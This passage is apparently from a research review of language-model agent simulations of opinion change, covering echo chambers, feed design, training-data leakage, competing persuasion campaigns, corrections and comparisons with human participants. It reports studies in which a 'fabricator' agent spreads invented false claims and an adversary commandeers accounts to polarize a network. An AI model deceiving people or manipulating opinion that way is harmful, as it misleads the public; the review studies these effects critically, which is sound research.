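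The two populations answered different questions, so these figures don't show that Zimbabweans are easier to persuade than Peruvians, even in simulation. The Peruvian agents discussed whether trade raises wages, while the Zimbabwean agents discussed whether a girl should follow her family's wishes about marriage even if she doesn't want to marry. "Negative" news argued that she shouldn't have to. Llama 4 Maverick, the model behind the agents, may also produce that view by default, which would explain why the opposite message failed. As with the committed minorities at +2, subtracting the drift doesn't rule this out.

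In another test, the researchers compared two ways of exposing the Zimbabwean agents to Dutch views on marriage. Five Dutch news organizations had a larger effect on the agents' opinions than 50 ordinary Dutch users did, and the researchers conclude that news organizations are more influential. But the feed reserved at least one post in five for news, whereas posts by Dutch users made up less than 2% of what the Zimbabwean agents read. The news had at least ten times the exposure, so it could have had more influence in total even if each item was less persuasive.

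### Adding a few opponents

A natural remedy for a one-sided feed is to add posts from the other side. *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that supported no party. In the first experiment, which had 50 runs, the agent read a discussion among ten Republican-aligned agents about a Joe Biden tweet on climate. In the second, three Democratic-aligned agents joined the discussion. Before and after reading, the non-partisan agent rated its "love" and "hate" for each party from 0 to 10. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the average changes and the non-partisan agents' final positions.

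| | Ten Republicans | With three Democrats added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love for Republicans | +3.08 | +2.68 |
| Hate for Republicans | −1.38 | −0.76 |
| Love for Democrats | −1.02 | −0.22 |
| Hate for Democrats | +1.74 | +1.64 |
| Became Republican | 64% | 46% |
| Became Democratic | 4% | 2% |
| Strongly hated the other party | 62% | 44% |

The three Democrats prevented most of the agent's loss of love for the Democratic Party, but did little to stop the agent from warming to Republicans or coming to hate Democrats. Republicans made up 77% of the partisans even with the three Democrats present.

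The change in party choice is less certain than it appears in the table. If the second experiment also had 50 runs, the 18-point fall in the share that became Republican has a 95% interval from about −1 to 37 points. The researchers also counted an agent as a party supporter once its love for that party reached 5 and exceeded its love for the other, so a small shift near 5 could change its category.

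The study had no run in which the agent answered the questions again after reading a neutral discussion or no discussion at all. It also had no run with ten Democrats. So part of the shift could come from Gemini's default stance, or from a tendency to side with whatever group an agent has just read.

### Feeds that favor similar opinions

A ranked feed scores each available post and shows the agent the highest-scoring ones. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), the score depends on how popular and recent the post is, and on how close its author's opinion is to the reader's. The paper warns that rewarding closeness could itself create echo chambers.

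*Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter rule, like the one in bounded-confidence models. Its 50 GPT-4o mini agents had opinions from −2 to +2. For 30 days, each agent read only neighbors whose opinions were within 2 points of its own, so an agent at +2 never read anyone below 0.

The variance of the language-model agents' opinions rose by 0.58 in two networks designed to resemble real social networks, and by 0.94 in a random one. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which averages opinions, variance fell by 0.22 to 0.24, so something other than averaging must have made the agents more extreme. One agent started with a balanced view of euthanasia and strongly rejected it by the eighth day, after reading about its ethical risks and the value of life.

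Wang and colleagues report that echo chambers also formed when they removed the similarity rule, so the feed is not the only cause. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulation to test what the result depends on. They obtained almost the same rise in variance in one network, 0.590 compared with 0.584. Showing agents random or opposing opinions instead of similar ones greatly reduced the variance, so the feed did contribute.

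The design of the agents also affected the results. Sarangi and colleagues moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform and changed their memory and language model. The table shows the final variance and the correlation between agents' opinions and those of their neighbors.

| Language model and memory | Variance | Correlation with neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, original memory | 2.99 | 0.41 |
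| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini, simpler memory, no record of its own past decisions | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original memory | 2.61 | −0.11 |

All four populations ended up more divided than an even spread of opinions over the five whole numbers from −2 to +2, which has a variance of 2. But the Qwen agents no longer resembled their neighbors, so there was no echo chamber in that population.

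A limit on activity can also hide differences between feeds. In another experiment by Sarangi and colleagues, agents could take up to 12 actions per round, such as posting or liking. Ranked and chronological feeds seemed equally engaging because nearly all the agents reached the limit. When the researchers raised it to 20, one ranked feed produced 16.9 actions and the chronological feed 15.6. Prompts that asked for more realistic behavior then reduced activity to as little as two actions and narrowed or removed the difference. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests whether echo-chamber simulations are similarly sensitive by varying feed size, memory and network.

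*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of recommendation with a run that had none. One added permanent links between agents, and the other showed individual posts to agents outside the author's network. Both generally increased the variance of opinions and their average distance from neutral, by up to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. But both also made agents read more posts. Recommending the same number of randomly chosen posts would show how much of the increase comes from reading more and how much from the choice of posts.

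### Redesigning the feed

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether changing how feeds rank posts would fix the problems of social media, as it should if ranking causes them. They simulated 500 agents with personas from a US election survey. Agents could post, repost and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from other accounts. They measured who followed whom, not whether agents' opinions changed.

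The agents mostly followed members of their own party. The E-I index (the share of links between groups minus the share within groups) averaged −0.84, meaning only 8% of links crossed party lines. Followers were also very unevenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 (0 means all agents have the same number, and values near 1 mean a few have nearly all). More partisan agents had slightly more followers.

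The researchers tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would probably accept:

- Showing the five posts from other accounts in chronological order reduced the Gini coefficient to 0.51, and the most-followed agent's audience from 203 to 56. But it didn't reduce party divisions, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- Favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning raised the share of links across party lines to 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan agents. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.
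- Favoring posts from the other party had little effect, because agents continued to engage mainly with their own side.
- Showing less of the most reposted content made attention somewhat more equal.
- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding biographies, changed little.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform used one to fill half of each feed with popular posts. The chronological version is the better test. Without the ranking, party divisions remained but much of the inequality disappeared, so the test supports their conclusion only for party divisions.

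### What the model may already know

A simulation of past events can also suffer from leakage, meaning that the language model learned the outcome in training. A model trained on reports of Americans' worsening opinions of China could make its agents more negative each year, whatever articles they receive.

Sukiennik and colleagues don't discuss whether GPT-4o could have learned the poll results in training, although nearly all the polls they try to reproduce came out before OpenAI released the model in May 2024. The agents' errors were too large for them to have simply repeated the polls, but the model could still have learned the direction of the trend. There is some evidence against this, because GPT-4o's ratings fell at a similar rate when the stories were swapped to be about the United States, where remembering polls about China should not have helped. However, the model may have recognized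 the original stories despite the swap.

Zhu and colleagues could have made a cleaner test by reporting errors separately for the last five of their 20 quarters, which came after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024. They report errors only for the whole period. In Reji's simulation, later information can enter through the news search as well as through training, because the agents search the live web for news of the march and can find articles written after the simulated date.

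Zhang and colleagues argue that leakage doesn't explain their results, because each agent answers individually and never sees the national survey figures. This argument is only partly convincing, since every agent's persona includes its country, and a model that has learned what people there tend to think can use this in each answer. Leakage is less likely to distort their estimates of the effect of news, because the surveys contain no record of how these agents would respond to an invented news outlet, and knowledge that affects the runs with and without news equally cancels out when they are compared.

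Simulations of feeds don't try to reproduce a particular poll, but their results can still leak from training data. Echo chambers are a familiar idea, and a model may have learned that partisans are supposed to follow their own side. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with Llama and DeepSeek models, so the patterns are less likely to be a quirk of one model. They could still come from leakage, because all the models were probably trained on text about echo chambers.

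Researchers can check for leakage by giving agents the date but no news and seeing whether their opinions still follow the polls. A stronger test is to predict a poll that nobody has conducted yet. Zhang and colleagues consider predicting future events the only reliable way to validate such trends, because training data may already contain the outcomes of past events.

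## Competing campaigns, their timing and corrections

Few of the biased sources described so far faced organized opposition. Real campaigns usually do, and their opponents also decide when to spend and try to undo the other side's gains. Nasim and Fay simulated such a contest with thirty agents, each reading the current opinions of four others. A "proponent" argued that a claim was true and a "challenger" that it was false, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

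Each side can make 250 deliveries. Each delivery shows the side's current message to one randomly chosen agent, so an agent receives about eight messages from each side on average over the 25 campaign rounds. Before writing a message, a campaigner sees its own last message, how many deliveries it has left, how many agents the other side has just reached, and five of the population's opinions, but no stance scores. The campaign is followed by eight rounds without campaign messages.

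More agents started by rejecting the claim than accepting it, and the rest were undecided. The researchers assigned these starting attitudes because in a pilot, where agents chose their own, every agent hedged and scored 0. The study covered eight claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Model's default stance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The MMR vaccine (measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism | Clearly false | −0.99 |
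| 5G networks harm health | Clearly false | −0.85 |
| Approved genetically modified (GM) foods pose distinctive health risks | Mostly false | −0.75 |
| Remote work reduces productivity | Contested | −0.37 |
| Social media is a principal cause of the rise in teenagers' mental-health problems | Contested | −0.16 |
| Economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions | Contested | −0.05 |
| Nuclear power is the safest large-scale source of electricity | Well supported | +0.20 |
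| Vaccination has greatly reduced childhood deaths | Well supported | +0.89 |

Each claim had 20 runs without a campaign, 16 with only the proponent, 16 with only the challenger and 16 with both. The other 448 of the 992 runs tested timing and network structure.

### The population without a campaign

Without a campaign, the mean stance drifted toward the evidence. It fell by 0.15 on the MMR claim, rose by 0.15 on childhood deaths, and moved least on the contested claims, where it fell slightly. These drifts are small compared with the default stances, probably because the design gives agents' starting opinions a weight of 0.3.

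With both campaigns active, mean stance on the MMR claim fell by nearly 0.4, and the drift still accounted for about two fifths of that fall.

The populations also lost between 29% and 45% of their stance variance on every topic. The size of this loss was almost unrelated to the size of the drift (correlation 0.17).

### Net shifts

After subtracting the drift, Nasim and Fay found that a campaign's effect depended more on the claim than on the side the campaigner was told to take. By the end of the quiet rounds, no campaign condition had raised acceptance of the three false claims, but every condition had raised acceptance of the two well-supported ones. Even when the challenger campaigned alone, acceptance rose by a net 0.08 on nuclear power and 0.21 on childhood deaths.

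The two sides moved the population in opposite directions only on the contested claims. When the topic was social media, each side campaigning alone shifted the mean opinion by about 0.05, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled when both campaigned. When the topic was remote work, no campaign moved the mean by more than 0.05.

The main text states that the effects did not fade in the quiet rounds on any topic, but the appendix shows exceptions on 5G and GM food. On both topics, the proponent's campaign produced a small rise that disappeared once the messages stopped, while the challenger's effect lasted. Only the shifts towards the model's default stance therefore persisted on these claims.

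### Campaigners that argue the other side

Most of these populations received very little misinformation, so we can't conclude that they resist it. Nasim and Fay had another model judge which side each campaign message argued, without being told who wrote it. This tests side fidelity, meaning whether a campaign agent's messages argue its assigned side. The proponent of the MMR claim was assigned to argue that the vaccine causes autism, but 97% of its messages argued that it does not. Typically, the proponent refused the task and then debunked the claim.

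The MMR runs therefore had two debunking campaigns rather than one spreading misinformation and one correcting it, and even the "proponent-only" runs had a debunking campaign. The agents saw almost no arguments for the false claim, so we can't tell from a fall in acceptance how they would have reacted to one.

On 5G, the proponent asserted the claim in only 7% of its messages and hedged in 55%. A campaigner that sends messages throughout the campaign writes 25, so the population would see about two that clearly supported the claim. The challenger also argued for claims it was supposed to oppose, in 58% of its messages on childhood deaths and 22% on nuclear power.

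The 22% probably can't explain the whole result on nuclear power. Most of the challenger's messages on that topic argued against the claim or hedged, yet acceptance rose. Extra messages of any kind may have moved agents towards the default stance, but the study had no run with neutral messages to test this.

GM food provides the best test of a false claim because both campaigners mostly argued their own sides. The proponent campaigned until round 25, but its advantage peaked around round 4 and then returned to zero in the quiet rounds. This is some evidence of resistance to the false claim, but a model may also write weaker arguments for a view it doesn't favor. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively when they defend positions they already hold. It also found that models free to choose a side were more likely to abandon their usual one when the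 judge's persona opposed it, so the side a campaigner argues may also depend on its audience.

Populations can be far more receptive when a campaigner does promote a falsehood. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims about things that don't exist, such as new products. One "fabricator" agent promoted each claim to five other agents, which exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. The fabricator and agents that had accepted the claim published supporting articles there.

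When asked directly, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, 33.7% to 96.0% of the agents accepted them, depending on the model and network. Acceptance was highest with Qwen3-32B and lowest with the two Claude models. The fabricator apparently ran on the same model as its audience, so acceptance may have been lower with Claude because the agents were more skeptical or because the fabricator was less willing to lie.

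The models' training data includes a great deal about vaccines and autism but nothing about an invented product, so they have less basis for rejecting these claims than the one about MMR. Acceptance in four Qwen models fell from 97.8% for highly plausible claims to 82.4% for impossible ones, and it was lower for claims about mathematics than for those about commerce. Prior knowledge therefore helps models reject such claims, but much less than the MMR result might suggest.

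### When to spend

Nasim and Fay used the claim about economic growth to test the timing of campaigns, because the population drifted least on it. Here 76% of the proponent's messages and all of the challenger's argued the assigned side, and the rest hedged. Each side chose one of three schedules in advance:

- **Early** spending reaches about 28 of the 30 agents in each of the first nine rounds.
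- **Sustained** spending reaches ten agents in each of the 25 rounds.
- **Late** spending reaches about 28 agents in each of the last nine campaign rounds.

This gives nine combinations. The payoff is the net shift after the quiet rounds, which the proponent wants to raise and the challenger wants to lower. The table covers the four combinations without sustained spending. The figure for late against early is calculated from the other three payoffs and the average difference the researchers report.

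| | Challenger early | Challenger late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proponent early | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Proponent late | about +0.09 | +0.03 |

The proponent does better when the two schedules differ, and the challenger does better when they match. If both spend early, the proponent's payoff is +0.06. The proponent can raise it to +0.09 by moving late, but the challenger then also moves late and cuts it to +0.03. The proponent returns to early spending and gets +0.15. The challenger then does the same, and the payoff returns to +0.06.

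Neither the table nor the full set of nine combinations contains a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of fixed schedules where neither side could do better by changing its own. Each side can still choose its schedule at random to stay unpredictable. With only the four combinations above, the proponent should spend early 40% of the time and the challenger should spend early 80% of the time, which gives an average payoff of about +0.08. The proponent comes out ahead in all nine combinations, so timing affects only how much it gains.

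The evidence for this pattern is thin. Each combination had only eight runs (16 when both sides spent throughout), and the 95% intervals extend 0.03 to 0.10 either side of the estimates, enough to change several of the comparisons. Repeatedly resampling the runs produced tables with no equilibrium 81% of the time, not much more than the 70% expected for three-by-three tables of random numbers.

In a direct comparison of the four combinations above, the proponent gained 0.08 more on average when the schedules differed, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.14. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated these four in two other settings, with differences of 0.09 on childhood deaths and 0.07 in a network with two opposed communities.

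In the repetition on childhood deaths, however, the challenger argued for the claim in most of its messages, so the two campaigns were not really opponents. Campaigns pushing mostly the same way may achieve more when they spread their messages over more rounds. The only independent test between real opponents is therefore the network with two communities, and its interval runs from 0.002 to 0.137.

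Nasim and Fay also replayed every delivery on numerical agents that follow a bounded-confidence model with some retention. One delivery moves a neutral agent by 0.1. With these agents, both sides did best by spending late, and this was the only equilibrium in every resample.

Retention favors late spending because it removes 30% of a push's effect each round, leaving only about 0.3% after 16 rounds. But late spending was still the equilibrium when the researchers removed retention, so there must be another reason too. They attribute the different pattern in language-model agents to how these agents reinterpret messages in light of what they have already written. Whatever the mechanism, rounds without an opponent must help the proponent more than the challenger, or the gains from avoiding each other would cancel out.

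### An early burst of debunking

The timing study grew out of *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation* (Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim, 2025), in which one language model spread misinformation and another debunked it. Each message went to the whole audience of 50 numerical agents. A judge model rated each message's potency, and more potent messages used up more of the debunker's limited resources.

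At the start, 40% of the audience sided with the debunker and 20% with the misinformation. With the widest confidence threshold, these shares rose to 50% and 38% over 100 rounds. When the researchers let the debunker send stronger messages for the first 20 rounds, its share peaked at 52%, which is one agent more than 50% in an audience of 50. This strategy used up resources so quickly that the researchers stopped these runs after 50 rounds.

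They conclude that early debunking helps in the short term but reduces later influence. The peak is consistent with this, but it doesn't show what happened after round 50. Every run included a debunker, so the results don't show how much misinformation debunking prevented. The potency ratings are also not very reliable, since agreement between two judges ranged from 0.09 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

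As printed, the update rule moves an agent *away* from a neighbor whose opinion is within the threshold, the reverse of the usual bounded-confidence rule. This may be a misprint. But polarization was greatest with the widest threshold, where the usual model tends to produce agreement, so the code may have contained the same error.

### An adversary that wants polarization

An adversary may want to drive people apart rather than help one side win. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) simulates such an adversary, which takes over two, four or six accounts. Each account moves to the end of the opinion scale it already leans towards, posts more often and becomes harder to persuade. In the main version, its opinion then stays fixed.

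Manipulators raised polarization, measured as variance, above its level in the same network without manipulation, and adding more of them raised it further. They were most effective when spread across communities on both sides, each in a community that already leaned its way. Manipulators whose own opinions could still change had much less effect.

Part of the increase comes from the manipulators' own extreme positions, which count towards the variance. But polarization kept growing during the runs, so other agents must have moved too. The researchers plot these effects but don't state their sizes in the text, and each is an average of only ten runs. Including manipulators in the variance is a problem that may also affect Dhayalkar's results on committed agents.

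In Nasim and Fay's simulation, by contrast, every campaign left the population less polarized than it would have been otherwise. The results probably differ because their campaigners wrote to random agents, while the manipulators spoke mainly to people who already leaned their way. In their simulation, the agents furthest from a message moved most, which narrowed the spread of opinion.

Segregation alone didn't reverse the result. In one test, Nasim and Fay divided the agents into two communities whose mean starting attitudes were 0.89 apart. For two groups of equal size, the variance between them is a quarter of the squared distance between their means, here 0.89²/4, or about 0.20. On the claim about economic growth, this variance fell to 0.13 without a campaign, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.72. Most campaigns reduced the variance between the communities by another 0.05 to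 0.08 and hardly changed the variance within each one.

Campaigns didn't reach both communities equally, though. The proponent raised the rejecting community's mean by about 0.25, but the challenger barely moved the accepting one, with a net shift of −0.03, compared with −0.09 when the communities weren't divided by opinion.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tried to undo the manipulation, in one approach by turning selected accounts into moderators. Neutral moderators always posted balanced messages, while contrarian ones took the side opposite to most of their neighbors. Contrarians generally worked better against manipulators, but without manipulators they could increase polarization by introducing extreme views.

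The researchers also tested measures that applied to the whole network: adding neutral posts or random older posts to what agents read, creating links between strangers, filtering out half of the extreme content, and making everyone post more. Under attack, networks with any of these measures were less polarized than an unprotected network, but generally more polarized than a network that was not attacked.

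Making everyone post more had a notable effect, probably because it reduced the manipulators' share of posts. An agent's chance of posting next is its activity divided by the total activity of all agents. If six manipulators have an activity of 1 and 94 other agents have 0.1, the manipulators write 6/15.4, or 39%, of all posts. Raising the others' activity to 0.3 cuts this to 18%, so the intervention doesn't need to persuade anyone.

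### Correcting a belief that has spread

Silencing the source of a false claim may achieve little once others have accepted it. When Yu and colleagues withdrew their fabricator after five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five. Keeping the fabricator active added at most 2.6 points. After the withdrawal, its articles remained on the simulated web, and the agents that believed them kept their memories and wrote more.

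Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found similar persistence among agents that read no articles. Thirty agents running on small models judged a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston after seeing what share of their neighbors believed it. The researchers gradually added committed believers until the others agreed, and the consensus remained after they had removed all of them.

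Implausible forecasts needed the largest number of committed agents to become the consensus, but once established they persisted as well as the others. However, the experiment only removed support for the consensus and added no opposition, so agents whose neighbors all agreed had no obvious reason to change their minds.

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with a baseline in which the fabricator withdrew and nobody intervened. The baseline results match those for Qwen3-8B, so the tests probably used only that model.

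| Defense | Agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by all five agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" labels on the original web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent, from round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels had little chance of working because the labeled pages didn't mention the invented things, so they gave agents no evidence against the claims. Refutation articles seem to have worked on whole groups or not at all, since nearly all the remaining acceptance came from groups that unanimously accepted the claim. Sending the correction directly to every agent worked best, reducing acceptance by 57 points, but more than a quarter of agents still believed the claim.

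Yu and colleagues conclude that targeted correction works better than generic prevention. But the corrections named the false claim and the preventive measures didn't, so the study doesn't show that correcting is better than preventing. A specific warning before the claim spread might have worked even better. The study also included no true claims, so it can't rule out that agents would drop a true belief just as readily if the platform told them it was false.

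Warnings given in advance have had mixed results on single models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested "prebunks", messages that prepare a reader for misinformation. Examples of misinformation lowered the credibility ratings that Gemma 2 and gpt-oss gave false items by 0.24 and 0.35 points, but had no effect on Llama 3.1. Full prebunking messages raised Llama's ratings of false items by 0.23 to 0.27 points. Models also sometimes acted on information they had rated as untrustworthy, so a lower credibility rating doesn't guarantee safer behavior.

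Whether fact-checking appears to work depends on what researchers measure. Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built MOSAIC, a simulated social network in which agents like, share and flag posts. They compared a network without moderation to networks with third-party fact-checking, community fact-checking or both. With third-party fact-checking, agents engaged more with both factual and false posts, and this held for all three language models tested.

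When total engagement rises, engagement with false posts can rise even as their share of the total falls. Suppose engagement with factual posts rises from 100 to 150 and engagement with false posts rises from 100 to 110. The false share then falls from 50% to about 42%.

Agents may also correct one another if they see arguments from both sides. Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, had pairs of agents judge real rumors, read one text supporting each rumor and one refuting it, discuss them and judge again. The table shows the average change in the share of correct judgments, calculated from the results for each persona.

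| Model | Texts written by a language model | Texts written by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.02 | −0.05 |

Only Llama improved substantially. The human texts were social media replies about a third as long as the model-written ones, so the difference may reflect length and detail rather than authorship. The model may also have written better arguments for whichever side it could identify as true, a subtler version of the side-fidelity problem. Borah and colleagues compared judgments before and after but had no group that discussed the rumors without reading the texts, so they can't separate the effect of the texts from the effect of the discussion.

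They also report that pairs with different personas, such as one rural and one urban agent, did better than pairs with the same persona. The advantage was less than one percentage point with model-written texts and about three points with human-written ones.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested more strictly whether discussion corrects errors. They gave some agents a misleading passage and compared the group's answer with a majority vote among agents that had the same exposure but never talked. When one agent in three was misinformed, debate did no better than the vote. It helped only when most agents were misinformed, improving accuracy by up to 0.24, or 0.29 when the group had to reach consensus.

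Discussion can also spread an error faster than its correction. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one agent gave false testimony about a fact and another gave true testimony. Of the agents that had only the true evidence after the first round, 83% had also received the false evidence by the second. Only 38% of those that began with the false evidence had received the true evidence by then. Even among agents that had both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

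## How well the simulations match people and live agent networks

The campaigns and corrections in the previous section changed what language models wrote, but people may respond differently. Several studies have tested this by showing people and agents the same messages, and in all of them the agents changed their opinions more readily than people did.

### The same discussions with people and with agents

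DEBATE, the benchmark by Chuang and colleagues, compares whole discussions. It contains the conversations of 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 disputed statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale and gave their reasons. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of their group. At the end, they privately rated the statement again. The researchers therefore know everything each person read from the others.

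They then created a "digital twin" of each participant, an agent whose prompt contains that person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first public post. The twins held the rest of the discussion among themselves. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group.

| | Public posts | Private ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
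| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private, the twins' opinions converged more than three times as much as people's. The difference in public posts is weaker evidence, because it is smaller than the standard errors (0.17 for people and 0.14 for Llama).

The twins converged too much partly because they were too responsive to their partners. People also tended to move towards their first partner's stance, but less strongly. In one discussion, a participant thought throughout that mainstream news organizations were biased and untrustworthy, but the participant's twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

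Training on human discussions reduced the excess convergence, including on topics outside the training data, and it also helped versions of Qwen and Mistral. It was less successful at predicting how each person's opinion would change. Errors were larger when the twins replied to one another than when they replied to the real human messages, so mistakes carry over from one round to the next.

### Matching one person with one agent

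Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how well language models predict a single opinion update. They had 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on each of three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their stance on a five-point scale before and after reading, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then received each person's profile, starting stance and the comments that person had read, and predicted the final stance and the ranking.

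Five of the six models showed no clear bias in either direction on average. Their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.82 points (GPT-5 mini), and the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.90. This is weaker support for the models than it seems, because people often kept their starting stance, and copying that stance would probably also have given fairly accurate predictions.

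The models could roughly predict people's final stances, but they revised their own stances less like people did. They changed stance more often than people, but by smaller amounts, and most models chose the neutral option too often. Their rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, so they could not predict what had persuaded people.

When the models had to infer the starting stance from a person's demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got both the starting and final stances wrong. Removing the demographic and personality details from the prompt made no consistent difference. This is a problem for opinion simulations, many of which rely on such details and assign starting stances at random.

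Even a simulation that starts with real people's stances uses them only in the first round. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which errors from one round carry over into the starting stances of the next. Suppose that 30% of people change their stance in each round, but 50% of agents do. After one round, 70% of people and 50% of agents have never changed their stance. If changes are independent across rounds, only 17% of people and 3% of agents have never changed after five rounds.

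A network experiment produced a similar result. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 people who rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and then revised their own. Twelve openly available models, acting as digital twins of these participants, went through the same steps. The study measured conformity as the correlation between a participant's distance from the others' average rating and the change that followed. This correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for eleven of the twelve models, at 0.34 to 0.55, although the difference was statistically clear for only eight.

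However, the twins generated their own starting ratings, so their ratings were not the same distance from the rest of the group's as those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 4, starting ratings averaged 2.25 for people and 1.45 for the six models that reason before answering. Two thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have judged them more accurately than the participants did. A twin that starts from its model's default stance can't show how a misinformed person would react to the group.

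### What the persona contributes

Most simulations of politics rely on personas built from survey answers. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested how much these personas affect the outcome. They used the platform that Larooij and Törnberg had built to test social media feeds, and changed only what the personas contained. They first removed the people and groups that the agent "loves" and "hates", then its party, and then its 2020 vote. The agents kept their demographics, interests, main political concerns and general ideology, such as "slightly liberal".

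Hardly any agent with a full persona followed a member of the other party. Removing all three parts of the persona raised the share of links across party lines close to the 21.5% that another study found among US legislators on Twitter. Most of the increase came from removing the lists and the party together. Removing these statements only from the biographies that other agents could read had little effect.

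Larooij and Törnberg concluded that party divisions can arise without a ranking algorithm. But their personas told agents whom to love and hate, so the divisions may have come from the prompts.

The exaggeration was present before the agents interacted. When asked to rate both parties from 0 to 100, agents with full personas favored their own by 15 points more than the survey respondents they represented. Removing the lists from the personas eliminated this difference. Every Democratic agent also described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents said the same of Democrats. These descriptions changed only when the researchers removed party affiliation as well.

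No version of the persona matched all the human data. After all three removals, the agents were less partisan than the survey respondents. 46% of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, whereas 33% of liberals in a study of politically engaged Twitter users followed conservatives. A researcher who tested only one outcome could therefore choose a persona that matched it and miss errors in the others.

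Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records what people think about an issue but often not how much they care about it. The persona turns each answer into an instruction that the model reads before every decision. Someone who rates the National Rifle Association (NRA) 10 out of 100 may not think about it for months, but the agent reads "You hate the NRA" every time it chooses a post.

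This experiment removed information instead of rewording it. The researchers cite a purer test of wording by Ye and colleagues, in which switching a persona between prose and a bulleted list changed how often agents cooperated by up to 76 percentage points.

### Caricature and missing variety

A persona becomes a caricature when it exaggerates whatever distinguishes a group. Comparing averages can miss this. In the following invented example, the two parties are the same size.

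| Support for a policy | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 70% | 90% |
| Republicans | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone | 55% | 55% |

The simulation matches overall support exactly, but the gap between the parties is 70 points instead of 30. There is also too little disagreement within each party. For example, 30% of the real Democrats oppose the policy, but only 10% of the simulated ones do. A simulated network therefore has many fewer agents who could argue the other side's case to members of their own party. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues that found the same pattern in survey answers, where the averages resembled those of people but the subgroups were too partisan.

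Pohl and colleagues found the opposite error, too many neutral answers, probably because their personas described demographics and personality without naming political enemies, so little in the prompts pushed the models toward strong positions. In both cases, the agents varied less than the people they represented. Pohl and colleagues' models also tended to find the same comments convincing whatever persona they had, while people disagreed with one another.

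Accuracy also varies between countries. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT's answers lean towards American cultural norms, so a persona with a foreign name and occupation may still express American views. Tests of opinion change can't yet show how large this problem is, because the people in DEBATE live in the United States and those in Pohl and colleagues' study live in the UK. Neither study shows how well a model would simulate a discussion in Zimbabwe or Peru, two countries in the news experiments described earlier.

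### What supporters and critics recommend

Supporters of these simulations value their low cost, the freedom to run tests that would be unethical on people, and the ability to run the same population with and without a campaign, which is impossible with a real town. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes earlier attempts to reproduce human studies as close but imperfect. Some simulations got the direction of an effect right but not its strength.

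Some researchers therefore recommend using simulations only for comparisons. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using them to find the most effective of several interventions, or to decide which published findings to retest on people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) treats its simulated results as hypotheses to test in experiments with people.

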